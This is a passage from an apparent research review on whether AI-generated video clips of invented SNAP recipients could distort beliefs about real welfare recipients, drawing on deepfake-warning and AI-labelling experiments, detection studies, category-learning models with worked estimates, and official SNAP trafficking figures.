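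Experiment 1 had no group that saw the deepfake without a warning, so its results can't be used to measure the warning's effect. Experiment 2 included such a group. The average guilt rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with the specific warning and −0.29 in the control group. The deepfake therefore raised ratings by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning, a source discount of about 63%. This estimate is rough because only 34 people saw the deepfake with the specific warning. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from about 0.2 to 1.6 points, or about a tenth to two-thirds of the original effect.

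Many participants did not believe the warning, which could explain part of the remaining effect. But the effect also appeared among those who said the video was a deepfake. In Experiment 1, these 52 people gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, and more than half of them explained that Carter was guilty because of what he said in the video. In Experiment 2, 47 such people, who had seen either the specific warning or a more general one, gave an average rating of 0.43, still above the control group's. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because those who believed the warning selected themselves and may have differed from the control group in other ways.

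In Experiment 1, the believers' average guilt rating was the same as the average for everyone who saw the warning, so the 23 people who did not think the video was fake must have given about the same ratings as the 52 who did. This is odd, because participants who were treating the video as evidence should have given lower ratings if they thought it was fake.

Clark and Lewandowsky raise a problem that may explain this result. John Carter does not exist, so participants were judging a fictional man from a video that was fake within the fiction. Some may have answered as they would if asked whether a film character is guilty, going by the events of the story even though they knew it was made up. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this confusion in participants' written explanations, but they accept that they cannot rule it out. A question about a real group would avoid the problem, because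 SNAP recipients exist and some true share of them sell their benefits.

Experiment 3 used generative AI throughout and a milder offence. In the video, Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confessed to eating meat. People who received a warning gave an average rating of 1.04 for whether she had done it, compared with 2.00 among people who saw a real actor give the same confession without a warning. The average was 0.67 among the 30 people who accepted that the flagged video was a deepfake. The experiment had no control group, so these ratings can only be compared with the midpoint of the scale. People without evidence should choose the midpoint, but they may not.

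General warnings about deepfakes also seem to make people discount real videos as well as fake ones. In Experiment 2, a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered guilt ratings for the fake video to 0.73, about as much as the specific warning did, although it did not make people any more likely to think the video was fake. It also lowered ratings for the real video, from 2.18 to 1.49.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, supports the main finding. It reports two experiments with 1,250 British participants each, about 250 per condition. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A specific warning reduced the video's effect on judgments of the politician's guilt but did not remove it. In the second experiment,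 a voiceover told some participants that the witness had fraud convictions and others that she was a respected doctor. The accusation still had roughly half as much effect when it came from the convicted fraudster with a warning as when it came from the doctor without one.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep using a discredited accusation because rejecting it leaves a gap in the story. If the politician was not driving, nobody knows who was. Dismissing an invented benefit cheat leaves no such gap, so on this account the clip might lose more of its influence than the accusation did. But the clip could also have made benefit cheats easier to imagine, and a warning does not undo that.

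### Labels on arguments

Two large experiments with written messages seem to contradict the deepfake results, because labeling a message as AI-written hardly changed how much it persuaded people. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the readers told that an AI was the author, 94.6% believed it, but this group was persuaded as much as readers who saw no label.

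The difference between those two groups was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label could therefore have removed at most about 18% of the persuasive effect, far less than the 63% reduction in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment.

The difference is most likely because testimony depends on its source more than an argument does. Good reasons for paying student athletes are equally good whoever wrote them, but a confession is worth something only if it comes from a person who knows the facts. The SNAP clips are testimony, so a viewer who believes an AI label has much more reason to discount them than a reader has to discount a policy argument. Gallegos and colleagues expected something similar. They pointed out that their messages relied on evidence and logic, and thought that a label would probably do more to make an AI message less persuasive if the message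 sounded more human, for instance by telling a personal story.

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) had a random sample of 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. Support for the policy barely changed (−0.022 points, p = 0.616).

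This last result is weaker evidence about persuasion than it looks, because every participant read an article and Wang and colleagues did not measure support beforehand. The article may not have changed anyone's mind, in which case there was no effect for the label to remove. Gallegos and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about support before and after.

However, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, found that visible flaws from a deepfaked face or voice made an educational video about viruses less credible, but viewers learned about as much from it. So if a label makes synthetic exemplars seem less trustworthy, researchers can't assume that it also protects viewers' beliefs about the group.

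Both label experiments date from mid-2024, when many people knew little about generative AI. In the British sample, 53% of those asked had heard at most a small amount about it or were unsure. The label also lowered perceived accuracy less among people who had first read a short explanation of the technology. Familiarity could therefore weaken the label's effect, although years of fake videos could just as well strengthen it.

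### Spotting AI video without a label

Many copies of the SNAP clips had no label, so viewers had to work out for themselves that the women were not real. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested how well untrained viewers can do this. They asked 87 people which of 36 silent clips, half of them real, were AI-generated. Viewers were right 60% of the time overall, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On clips that Google's Veo 3 had generated from a written prompt, they were right only 43% of the time.

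Viewers could barely tell the Veo 3 clips from real ones, judging 57% of the Veo 3 clips and 64% of the real clips to be real. They did much better with clips that a different program had made by animating a still picture, recognising 79% as AI-generated.

Only six clips came from Veo 3, and all the clips showed film scenes, historical footage or nature, so the figures may not apply to a clip of a woman shouting in a supermarket. Sound could give a fake away or make it more convincing. But these viewers knew that some clips might be fake and could replay each one as often as they liked, which few people do while scrolling. Detection has also probably become harder since Veo 3 came out in 2025.

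AI-generated faces can be easier to identify in still images. In Alvero and colleagues' study, raters offered a bonus for accuracy identified the eight AI faces from the hiring experiment as AI-generated in 79% of their judgments. Many participants in that experiment may therefore have suspected that the faces were fake, but the contrast still appeared.

Viewers may also be worse at spotting fakes of people unlike themselves. Spearing and colleagues made two versions of a deepfake witness, one with a British accent and one with an Indian accent. British participants found the Indian-accented witness more reliable and less likely to be fake, and gave higher guilt ratings after hearing her. The researchers had expected participants to trust her less. They tentatively suggest that people notice flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when they know the accent well, but the study used only one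 script and one actress. If they are right, AI-generated immigrants would be most convincing to people who have met few immigrants.

When many people mistake a fake for real, the average discount is small even if those who recognise the fake discount it heavily. Suppose 57% of viewers take a clip for real and respond to it fully, while the other 43% respond 37% as strongly, as in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment. The average effect would then be 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.37, or about 73% of what it would be if everyone were fooled.

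Labelling only some of the clips could make the rest more believable. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of which contained AI-generated or AI-altered images. Two-thirds of the participants saw labels on three of those six. The labels reduced belief that the events had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations. They also made the unlabelled images slightly more believable, by about a fifth as much. A viewer who has seen the label on one SNAP clip may therefore be a little more inclined to trust an unlabelled copy of another.

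### Using these results for beliefs about a group

None of these researchers showed people many invented members of a real group saying or doing something and then asked what share of the real group does the same. That experiment is needed to study the SNAP clips, though the existing experiments can replace parts of it.

The results from the financial-manager pictures are a reasonable guide to how synthetic exemplars might change beliefs about who receives SNAP. Participants saw pictures of financial managers who were mostly White men, and came to associate the job more with White men. Similarly, people who repeatedly see Black women presented as SNAP recipients could come to overestimate the share of recipients who are Black women or girls, which is 14.0%. The results are a poor guide to beliefs about behaviour, such as how many recipients sell their benefits, because the pictures showed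 only what managers looked like.

The confession video in Clark and Lewandowsky's study involves behaviour, and it shows that testimony can still influence people who know it is fake. But participants were judging the man in the video. A viewer who learns that the confession is fake loses the evidence against him, whereas a viewer who learns that a SNAP clip is fake loses only one example of the group. The 63% discount is therefore only a starting guess for how much people would discount a fake clip when forming a belief about a group.

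Glickman and Sharot did collect percentage estimates with a known right answer, but for moving dots. Participants judged what share of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, and after each judgment they saw the answer of an algorithm that overstated the share by about 25 points. In a version with 50 people and five blocks of trials, participants' estimates became five points too high on average, and the error grew by about one point per block. This suggests that a repeated bias can build up in people's numerical judgments. It doesn't show that invented people would have the same effect, because the algorithm gave participants a number, while viewers of a clip have to work one out themselves.

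The dot experiment also gives a reason not to ask viewers whether the clips influenced them. Participants said an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

It is also unclear whether AI video shifts beliefs more than a written story would. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of deepfakes published up to April 2024 and found inconclusive evidence that deepfakes are especially persuasive. Many of the experiments did not compare the deepfake with the same false claim in another form, such as text. Most of the studies also measured outcomes immediately after exposure, so they could not show whether an effect lasts until a viewer next thinks about the group.

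## Using models of category learning to predict the shift

Until someone runs the experiment on invented benefit recipients, any prediction of its result has to come from theory. Psychologists who study category learning have built mathematical models of how people judge a class from individual cases. These models predict both the size and direction of a shift in belief, and their predictions differ in ways that an experiment could resolve.

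### From remembered cases to an estimate

Exemplar models assume that people remember individual cases and work out what a category is like only when they need to. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) proposed an early version, in which the thing a person is judging brings similar cases to mind. Robert Nosofsky extended it into the generalised context model and set out that model in three steps in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*.

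The first step is distance. Each case is a point in a space whose dimensions are features such as age or education. For features that people can easily consider separately, the distance between two cases is the sum of their differences on each dimension. The second step turns distance into similarity:

similarity = exp(−c × distance)

Identical cases have a similarity of 1, and c sets how steeply similarity falls with distance. In the third step, a person deciding whether something belongs to a category adds up its similarity to every remembered member, counting a member once for each time it appeared. The probability of saying yes is this sum divided by the summed similarity to remembered cases in all categories.

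Nosofsky applied the model to an older experiment in which people learned to sort descriptions of strangers into two clubs by age, education and marital status. In the best fit, a mismatch on one feature cut similarity to exp(−2.12), or 12%, and a mismatch on two cut it to 1.4%. With this single fitted parameter, the model's rank order of the descriptions correlated at .95 with people's confidence about club membership and at .94 with their confidence that they had seen a description before. The model also reproduced the finding that people were surest about the most typical description of each club, although they had never seen it. Other researchers had read this finding as a sign of abstract knowledge. In the exemplar explanation, people are surest about this description because it resembles many members of its own club and few of the other.

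In 1992 the psychologists Eliot Smith and Michael Zárate applied the idea to judgments of people. *Development and Mental Representation of Stereotypes* (Sherman, 1996) describes their model as containing no stored stereotypes. Someone who meets a Black professor recalls Black people, professors and others who share features with him, and bases an expectation on them. Who comes to mind depends on attention, which the formula represents as a weight on each dimension, so a difference the person isn't attending to adds nothing to the distance. A viewer who is thinking about race might therefore recall the women in the SNAP clips when she sees a Black woman at a checkout, even if that woman has never claimed benefits.

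According to a US National Institutes of Health grant abstract on the model, people also store each case as they interpreted it. A viewer who thinks a clip is fake while watching it would then store it as a fake, whereas one who learns the truth a week later would already have stored the woman as real.

The same formula can answer a survey question about a group. The cue is now "a SNAP recipient", and the two categories are remembered recipients who sell their benefits and remembered recipients who don't. The estimate becomes the weighted share of remembered cases that have the trait:

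estimate = sum of (weight × similarity) over cases with the trait ÷ sum of (weight × similarity) over all cases

In Nosofsky's version, a case's weight is how often it appeared. For synthetic exemplars, the weight can also include the source discount. If a viewer counts a synthetic clip a fifth as much as a real case, its weight is 0.2 and the discount is 80%. Using the model to predict estimates of a percentage goes beyond Nosofsky's work, which fitted it to sorting and recognition.

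### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a viewer remembers 200 SNAP recipients from her own life and the media, 4 of whom sold their benefits, so she estimates that 2% of recipients do. She then sees 30 synthetic clips, each showing a different woman who says she sells her benefits. If all the cases are equally similar to the cue, similarity cancels out of the formula, and her new estimate depends only on the weight given to the clips.

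| Weight of each clip | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (taken as real) | (4 + 30) ÷ (200 + 30) | 14.8% |
| 0.2 | (4 + 6) ÷ (200 + 6) | 4.9% |
| 0 (ignored) | 4 ÷ 200 | 2.0% |

The estimate more than doubles even with an 80% discount, because the trait started out so rare in memory. The 63% discount from Clark and Lewandowsky's second deepfake experiment would give an estimate of 7.2%, if a discount measured when people judged one man also applied when they judged a group.

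At full weight, the first ten clips add 4.7 percentage points, the next ten 4.2 and the last ten 3.9, so the curve flattens slowly. It flattens much faster for a viewer who knows less about the group. If she remembers only 50 recipients, one of whom sold benefits, she also starts at 2%, but her first ten clips add 16.3 points and her last ten add 8.8.

Two of the simplifying assumptions probably make the estimated shift too small. The women in the clips may match the viewer's picture of a recipient better than most real recipients do. If real cases are half as similar to that picture as the clips are, the estimate at full weight rises to (2 + 30) ÷ (100 + 30), or 24.6%. The formula also allows a clip to have a weight above 1. If a shouting woman is three times as likely to come to mind as an ordinary acquaintance, the estimate is 94 ÷ 290, or 32.4%.

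Researchers can't look into anyone's memory and count the recipients, but they can still recover the source discount by comparing three randomly assigned groups. One sees no clips, one sees the clips and takes them as real, and one sees them with a label. The calculation is simplest with odds, meaning the share with the trait divided by the share without it. Adding cases that have the trait changes only the top of that fraction. In the example the odds are 4/196 without clips, 34/196 with clips at full weight and 10/196 with labelled clips, so

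weight = (10/196 − 4/196) ÷ (34/196 − 4/196) = 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2

The 196 cancels, so the calculation doesn't require knowing how many recipients anyone remembers. Using percentages instead of odds would give 0.22, which is a small error here but a larger one when the clips shift estimates a lot. If the clips barely change the estimates of people who believe them, the denominator is close to zero and the result means little.

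Two very different audiences can also produce nearly the same average estimate. If four in five viewers ignore the labelled clips and the rest give them full weight, the average is 4.6%, close to the 4.9% that results when every viewer gives them a weight of 0.2. Only the spread of individual answers would distinguish the two cases.

### Stored summaries

Prototype models replace the remembered cases with a summary. *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths, 2024) describes a prototype as having features that are frequent, average or otherwise representative of the category. A prototype learner assumes that the category's distribution has a fixed shape, so it needs to remember only the parameters, such as the mean. An exemplar learner instead estimates the shape from the cases it remembers.

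The two models can give the same number for a simple percentage. A viewer who stores only a running percentage and a rough sense of how many cases it is based on would also go from 2% to 14.8%. The models' predictions differ if she learns a week later that the clips were fake. An exemplar learner can find those 30 cases in memory and stop counting them, whereas a prototype learner has already blended them into the average and can't remove them without knowing how much they added. Continued influence is therefore what a prototype model would predict, but it doesn't rule out an exemplar model, since people may remember the woman and forget the correction.

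The models can also make different predictions about repetition. *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) describes a model in which every experience leaves its own memory trace, so watching one clip thirty times should work much like watching thirty different clips. An experiment by Bernadette Park and Reid Hastie, which Sherman summarises, counts against this. Participants remembered a group's behaviours better when the experimenters repeated them, but the repeats had no extra influence on how participants judged the group. Sherman points out that participants may have noticed the repeats and discounted them. Viewers of synthetic video could fail to notice repeats, because a generator can give each repeat of the same story a new face.

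### A learner who doubts the source

A Bayesian learner revises an earlier belief in proportion to the evidence, and changes it less if it was firmly held. In the simplest version, which Gershman and Cikara (2023) give in *Structure learning principles of stereotype change*, the new belief is a weighted average of the earlier belief and the average of the observed cases, with more weight on the observations as their number grows. If the earlier belief counts as much as 200 cases, the 30 clips get 30/230 of the weight, or 13%, and the answer is again 14.8%. The exemplar and Bayesian models agree because exemplar memory is one way a mind could carry out Bayesian reasoning, as Shi, Griffiths and colleagues (2010) propose in *Exemplar models as a mechanism for performing Bayesian inference*.

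But a good Bayesian also considers how the cases reached her, so she may treat a long one-sided run of clips mainly as evidence about whoever is posting them. Suppose the viewer in the example is 99% sure that the clips show recipients picked at random, and thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody picked or invented only sellers. She gives a random recipient a 2% chance of being a seller, while a handpicked one is certain to be. After one clip of a seller, her confidence that the sample is random drops from 99% to 66%. After a second, it is about 5%. Her estimate of how many recipients sell benefits rises from 2% to 2.3% with the first clip, then falls almost back to 2% with the second.

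Few people would reason this way if Klaus Fiedler is right. In *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases*, he argues that people judge a sample competently but can't correct for how it reached them. The sample may come from the outside world or from memory, and closeness, salience and the direction of attention can bias it in either case. In the worked example, a viewer who answers 14.8% has correctly calculated the share of recipients she remembers saying they sold their benefits (34 of 230), but she has treated the last 30 as if they had reached her in the same way as the first 200. Fiedler offers this kind of error as an alternative explanation for several familiar biases, including base-rate neglect and the devaluation of outgroups.

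An experimenter could separate the two accounts by telling some viewers that the app had picked the clips because they make people angry. A Bayesian viewer should then give the clips much less weight, even if she thinks every woman in them is real. A viewer of the kind Fiedler describes would accept the explanation but keep counting the clips as before. An AI label may be easier to use than an explanation of the app's choices, because the viewer only has to leave a case out, whereas correcting for selection requires her to imagine all the recipients the app did not show.

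### Traits that set a group apart

Pedro Bordalo and colleagues proposed in 2016 that people overweight traits that distinguish a group from others. *Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula. A trait's representativeness, R, is its share in the group divided by its share in a comparison group. In this model, the share people believe is the true share multiplied by R raised to a power ρ, rescaled so that all the shares add up to 100%. When ρ is zero there is no distortion, and a larger ρ means more distortion.

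Red hair among people of Irish descent is the usual example. According to *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025), about 10% of them have it, compared with under 2% of people worldwide. If we use 2% as the comparison and set ρ to 1 for illustration, red hair gets a weight of 10 × (10/2) = 50 and other colours get 90 × (90/98) = 82.7, so the believed share of red hair is 50 ÷ 132.7, or 38%. People who reason like this would be right that red hair is more common among people of Irish descent, but would greatly exaggerate the difference.

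In this account, stereotypes have a "kernel of truth" because people exaggerate real differences. Jeoung and colleagues caution that some stereotypes have no such basis and come from deliberate misinformation. To apply the formula to synthetic exemplars, we must assume that the clips change the shares people remember, and that the distortion then acts on those remembered shares. The formula also needs a trait that both groups can have, such as lying to a government office for money, rather than selling benefits, which only recipients can do.

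If ρ is 1, a viewer who remembers this kind of lying in 2% of recipients and 1% of everyone else would report 4% for recipients. If discounted clips raise the remembered share to 4.9%, as in the worked example, she would report about 20%. If she gave the clips full weight, she would report 75%. It is hard to believe anyone would give that answer, which suggests that ρ must be well below 1 if the account applies here at all. Still, because of the multiplication, a small change in memory could produce a much larger change in a survey answer.

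This account differs most clearly from the others in how it uses the comparison group. Suppose the viewer also saw clips of business owners lying to the tax office, until her memory put the share among other people at 4.9% too. R would then be 1, and her answer for recipients would fall from 20% to 4.9%. In the simple exemplar calculation, clips about business owners wouldn't change the estimate for recipients.

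### When viewers set a case aside

In the models described so far, every case has some effect on the belief about the group. But people can also set unusual members apart as exceptions, which leaves the belief unchanged. This is called subtyping. Weber and Crocker (1983) tested it with descriptions of lawyers. All participants received the same amount of information contradicting the stereotype of lawyers, but the experimenters concentrated it in a few lawyers for some participants and spread it across many for others.

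Three theories make different predictions for this comparison. If people keep a running account of the evidence, the arrangement should make no difference. If dramatic cases convert people, the concentrated version should change the stereotype more. If people set dramatic cases aside, that version should change the stereotype less, which is what happened. Another of Weber and Crocker's experiments suggested that this was because people saw the dramatic exceptions as unrepresentative of lawyers in general.

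Spicer and Sanborn (2017), in *A Rational Approach to Stereotype Change*, repeated the comparison with a measure much like the one a study of synthetic exemplars needs. They asked 116 students how many lawyers out of 100 had each of 16 traits, before showing them any descriptions and again after 6, 18, 36, 60 and 90 descriptions. Two-thirds of the traits in the descriptions contradicted the stereotype, such as "lazy" or "messy". Estimates for such traits rose as the descriptions accumulated, and were about seven lawyers per hundred higher when the experimenters had dispersed the traits. The gap seemed to narrow with more descriptions, but the narrowing was not quite significant (p = .062). The arrangement made no clear difference to estimates for traits that fitted the stereotype.

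Spicer and Sanborn concluded that students set cases aside rationally, giving a small cluster of exceptions less influence because it contained less evidence. Their comparison of models only weakly supports this. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, their preferred model scored 11,926 and a model without subtyping scored 11,929. The preferred model was also meant to explain the difference between concentrated and dispersed traits, but it fitted best when it put every lawyer in a separate cluster, and in that form it predicted no such difference.

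Gershman and Cikara extended the idea to a learner who sorts people into groups while learning what each group is like. The learner is more likely to place a new person in a group that is large and whose members resemble that person. Before the learner considers any traits, the chance that the next person starts a new group is α ÷ (n + α), where n is the number of people seen so far and α sets how readily the learner creates groups. After 200 people, with α at 10 (the value in most of their simulations), the chance is 4.8%. The chance rises if the person's traits fit the existing groups badly.

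In these simulations, moderately atypical members change the group most, which matches the pooled finding that they produce the most generalisation. Slightly atypical members are added to the group but change it little, and very atypical ones are never added. Gershman and Cikara also reproduced the finding that people who learned about an introverted lawyer changed their view of lawyers less if they also heard the size of his firm, apparently because any distinguishing detail can be a reason to treat someone as a special case. They also reproduced the finding that distracted people subtype less. If that holds for someone half-watching a feed, quick scrolling could produce more generalisation than careful viewing in a laboratory.

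Nearly all of this research used cases that contradicted a stereotype, whereas the SNAP clips confirm one. Gurwitz and Dodge (1977) compared both kinds with 130 female students, who read about three friends of a person belonging to a stereotyped group and then gave their impressions of that person. Confirming evidence increased stereotyping more when it was spread across the three friends than when it all concerned one. This suggests that ten women with one stereotypical trait each would increase stereotyping more than one woman with ten, and a video generator can produce ten women as easily as one. However, contradicting evidence reduced stereotyping more when it all concerned one friend, the opposite of what Weber and Crocker later found. The students also judged an individual rather than the group, so the result can only suggest what to test.

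Subtyping may protect a stereotype from correction more than it protects viewers from the clips. Rothbart (1996) argues in *Category-Exemplar Dynamics and Stereotype Change* that the name of a category brings its best-fitting members to mind, and that people give those members more weight. For a viewer who already pictures recipients as cheats, the woman boasting about her benefits fits well, while a recipient who works full-time looks like an exception. A viewer with friends on SNAP might instead treat the boasting woman as the exception.

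Subtyping and source discounting can produce the same estimate. A viewer who takes all 30 clips as real but dismisses 20 of the women as exceptions will estimate (4 + 10) ÷ (200 + 10), or 6.7%. A viewer who gives every clip a third of full weight because it may be fake will arrive at the same figure. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to ask viewers separately whether the women are real and whether they are typical.

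### When the estimate moves the wrong way

No weight between 0 and 1 can push the estimate below its starting point of 2%, so contrast needs a different explanation. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless offer one that, like the cues in McIntyre and colleagues' second analysis, concerns whether people include a case in their picture of what they are judging. A case they leave out can become a standard of comparison.

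Sherman describes an experiment of theirs in which people who had just thought about politicians involved in a scandal rated politicians in general as less trustworthy. This is assimilation, because the disgraced politicians belong to the group being judged. When people judge a named colleague instead, they should compare him with the disgraced politicians and see him as more honest. The same reasoning applies to the hiring experiment with AI faces, and it explains why the SNAP clips could produce assimilation for recipients as a class but contrast for one real recipient.

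A label could turn assimilation into contrast. A viewer who learns that the women are fake has a reason to exclude them, and might then think that real recipients are nothing like them. If people who saw labelled clips gave lower estimates than people who saw no clips, the recovered weight would be negative. That would be a sign of contrast, or of people overcorrecting for the clips' influence, and researchers shouldn't report it as a discount of more than 100%.

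### Groups that people already know

Sherman's experiments suggest that people judge familiar groups differently from new ones. In the first, 156 students read 10 or 40 statements about members of an unnamed student club, some of which described kind or intelligent behaviour. The students then either defined a word such as "kind" or decided whether it described the club. Afterwards they had to recall a particular member behaving that way. If judging the club had already brought members to mind, recall should have been faster after the judgment than after the definition.

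Sherman concluded that people judge a new group by recalling its members and later switch to a stored impression. After 10 statements, the two times differed, at 5.4 and 6.6 seconds. After 40 statements, they were almost equal, at 5.0 and 4.9 seconds.

The second experiment used engineers, whom people stereotype as intelligent, and priests, whom they stereotype as kind. Judging the group on a stereotypical trait did not speed up recall, even after only 10 statements. Judging it on other traits did, and recall took 4.6 seconds after a judgment compared with 8.0 after a definition. People seem to have judged from the stereotype when they had one and from remembered cases when they didn't. The statistical evidence is weak. The key difference in the first experiment was significant only in a one-tailed test, and the key interaction in the second had a p-value of .053.

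Clips could still affect beliefs about a group as familiar as welfare recipients. Sherman also asked students in the second experiment to rate the groups, and the ratings were more extreme after 40 statements than after 10, at 4.99 compared with 4.69 on a six-point scale. This held for the stereotypical traits too. So people can update a stored impression with each new case and don't need to recall the cases when asked about the group. After a month of clips, a viewer might give a higher estimate without remembering any of the women in them.

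Familiarity with the group should still make the shift smaller. If the viewer in the worked example remembered 2,000 recipients and 40 sellers, the 30 clips at full weight would raise her estimate from 2% to only 3.4%. The shift may also depend on how narrowly a clip defines the group. Groom, Sherman and colleagues (2005) found that people relied on remembered individuals to judge unfamiliar combinations, such as male elementary schoolteachers, but did so less for female elementary schoolteachers, for whom they already had a stereotype. Clips of invented SNAP recipients from a little-known immigrant group might therefore shift beliefs about that group more than beliefs about recipients in general.

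### Where the models disagree

The number of clips may not matter if viewers judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Three easily recalled clips could then shift beliefs as much as thirty. In the standard ease-of-retrieval experiment, people asked to list twelve examples of their own assertiveness rate themselves as less assertive than people asked to list six, supposedly because twelve are hard to think of. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, a meta-analysis of 263 studies, found that the feeling of ease accounted for about a third to a half of the effect, so something else must also contribute. Other researchers have also had trouble replicating the effect. These are reasons to vary the number of clips rather than assume it makes no difference.

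The table lists each model's predictions for five factors an experimenter could vary. These predictions follow from the assumptions described above, and most have not been tested with synthetic exemplars.

| What varies | Exemplar model | Prototype model | Bayesian learner who doubts sources | Bordalo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Each new case raises the estimate, by a little less each time | The same curve, if every case updates the average | A small rise, then a return towards the start as the run begins to look selected | Depends on how far the cases raise the trait's share above that in the comparison group |
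| Variety or repetition | Thirty views of one clip can count as much as thirty clips | Repeats add little if viewers recognise them | A repeat adds nothing, and new faces add something only if their sources seem independent | No separate prediction |
| Typicality | Cases count more the closer they are to the viewer's picture of a member | Unusual cases move the average further, unless viewers refuse to count them | Moderately unusual cases have the most effect, and viewers set extreme ones apart | The trait has to be rarer in other groups, whether or not the person looks typical |
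| Familiarity | A smaller shift, because more remembered cases dilute the new ones | A smaller shift, which can outlast any memory of the clips | A smaller shift, because the earlier belief is firmer | Exaggeration continues as long as the groups seem to differ |
| Labels | Work before or after viewing, if people remember which cases were fake | Work before viewing, but come too late once people have averaged the case in | Remove the effect at any time, if people believe them | No separate prediction |

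## Choosing the belief questions

Models of category learning mostly predict how common a viewer will think a trait is in a group. To test them, researchers need a question that measures this belief rather than a related one. Surveys about welfare and immigration often measure instead how large people think the group is, whether they like it, or what they think the government should do about it. Synthetic exemplars could change the answers to some of these questions but not others.

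### Seven quantities to keep apart

Suppose a viewer watches thirty synthetic clips in which Black women say that they sell their food stamps. The most direct question to ask her is what share of recipients sell their benefits. The reverse question is what share of people with a trait belong to the group, which is what the chart of SNAP use by ancestry showed. The reverse question is trivial for selling food stamps, because only recipients have any to sell. For race and sex, however, the two questions sound alike but have different answers. The Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) puts the number of recipients at 41.7 million. The 14.0% of recipients who are Black women or girls therefore number about 5.8 million, which is roughly 24% of the 24 million or so Black women and girls in the country.

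The size of the group is a third quantity, which links the other two. SNAP reaches about 12% of the population. A viewer might raise her estimate of the share of recipients who are Black women or girls by half, from 14% to 21%. To be consistent, she should also raise her estimate of the share of Black women and girls who receive SNAP by half, from 24% to 36%, or conclude that the programme is a third smaller than she thought. People's answers may not be this consistent, so a study that asks only one of the three questions could miss the effect or attribute it to the wrong belief.

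Perceived variability is how much people think the members of a group differ from one another. For a yes-or-no trait, the estimated share of members who have it already determines perceived variability, so researchers need a trait that comes in degrees, such as the size of the monthly benefit. Seeing thirty similar women could make a viewer think recipients are all alike. If she treats the women as exceptions, she could instead see recipients as more varied without changing her estimate of the average.

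Liking can also change by itself. A viewer who already thought that many recipients sell their benefits may be angrier after the clips but give the same estimate as before. She could even judge a new individual recipient, such as a neighbour who has just gone on SNAP, more favourably by contrast with the people in the clips.

Policy support is furthest from the belief about the group, and evidence on how the two are connected is mixed. In 2025 the polling company YouGov had 3,906 Americans estimate the size of five groups, including transgender people and gun owners. Half of them then saw the correct figures before answering questions about bathroom access and gun laws. Seeing these figures barely changed their views.

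Carpenter, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2025), in *Does Racial Animus Determine Redistributive Policy in the U.S.?*, found a large effect on support for welfare when they told people the true share of welfare recipients who are Black, which was 29%. They found no such effect in a parallel experiment on unemployment insurance, which carries less stigma. They reasoned that people with ill feelings towards Black people would support welfare more after learning that the share was lower than they had guessed, and less after learning that it was higher, while people without such feelings would not react. These opposite reactions can cancel out in an average, so a policy question cannot replace a question about the belief itself.

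### What counts as the truth

Researchers need to know the true share to tell whether a shift in an estimate is a distortion, as the study of failing farms showed. Even official records can leave that share uncertain. For example, African Americans make up 24.7% of all SNAP recipients but 29.6% of those whose race is recorded. If a viewer's estimate rises from 25% to 30%, it becomes less accurate by the first figure but more accurate by the second.

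The true share of recipients who sell their benefits is unknown. The Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2018) states that there is "not a standard recipient trafficking rate" and no overall rate of fraud by recipients. Trafficking is the official term for exchanging benefits for anything other than eligible food. The legal definition covers selling benefits for cash, but also stealing them and buying a product in a returnable container, throwing the product away and collecting the deposit.

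The official estimate of SNAP trafficking is given in dollars and stores. *The Extent of Trafficking in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (Wilson, 2021) estimated that trafficking diverted $1.0 billion a year from 2015 to 2017, or 1.6% of benefits. Under an older, looser definition, the share was 2.0%. About 12.7% of the stores that accept SNAP took part, or 14.3% under the older definition. Someone who half remembers the store figure could easily mistake it for a share of recipients.

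These figures come from stores that investigators examined because something looked suspicious. Wilson reweighted them by type, ownership, neighbourhood and volume of SNAP sales to represent all stores. Nobody knows how much of a guilty store's SNAP trade is trafficking, so the estimate uses assumed shares of 90% for small stores and 40% for large ones. It is meant to err on the high side, but investigators miss some trafficking, and a recipient who sells the use of her card to a neighbour may never deal with a guilty store. The GAO, the congressional watchdog, judged that trafficking by retailers could be anywhere from $960 million to $4.7 billion a year, when the official estimate was $1 billion.

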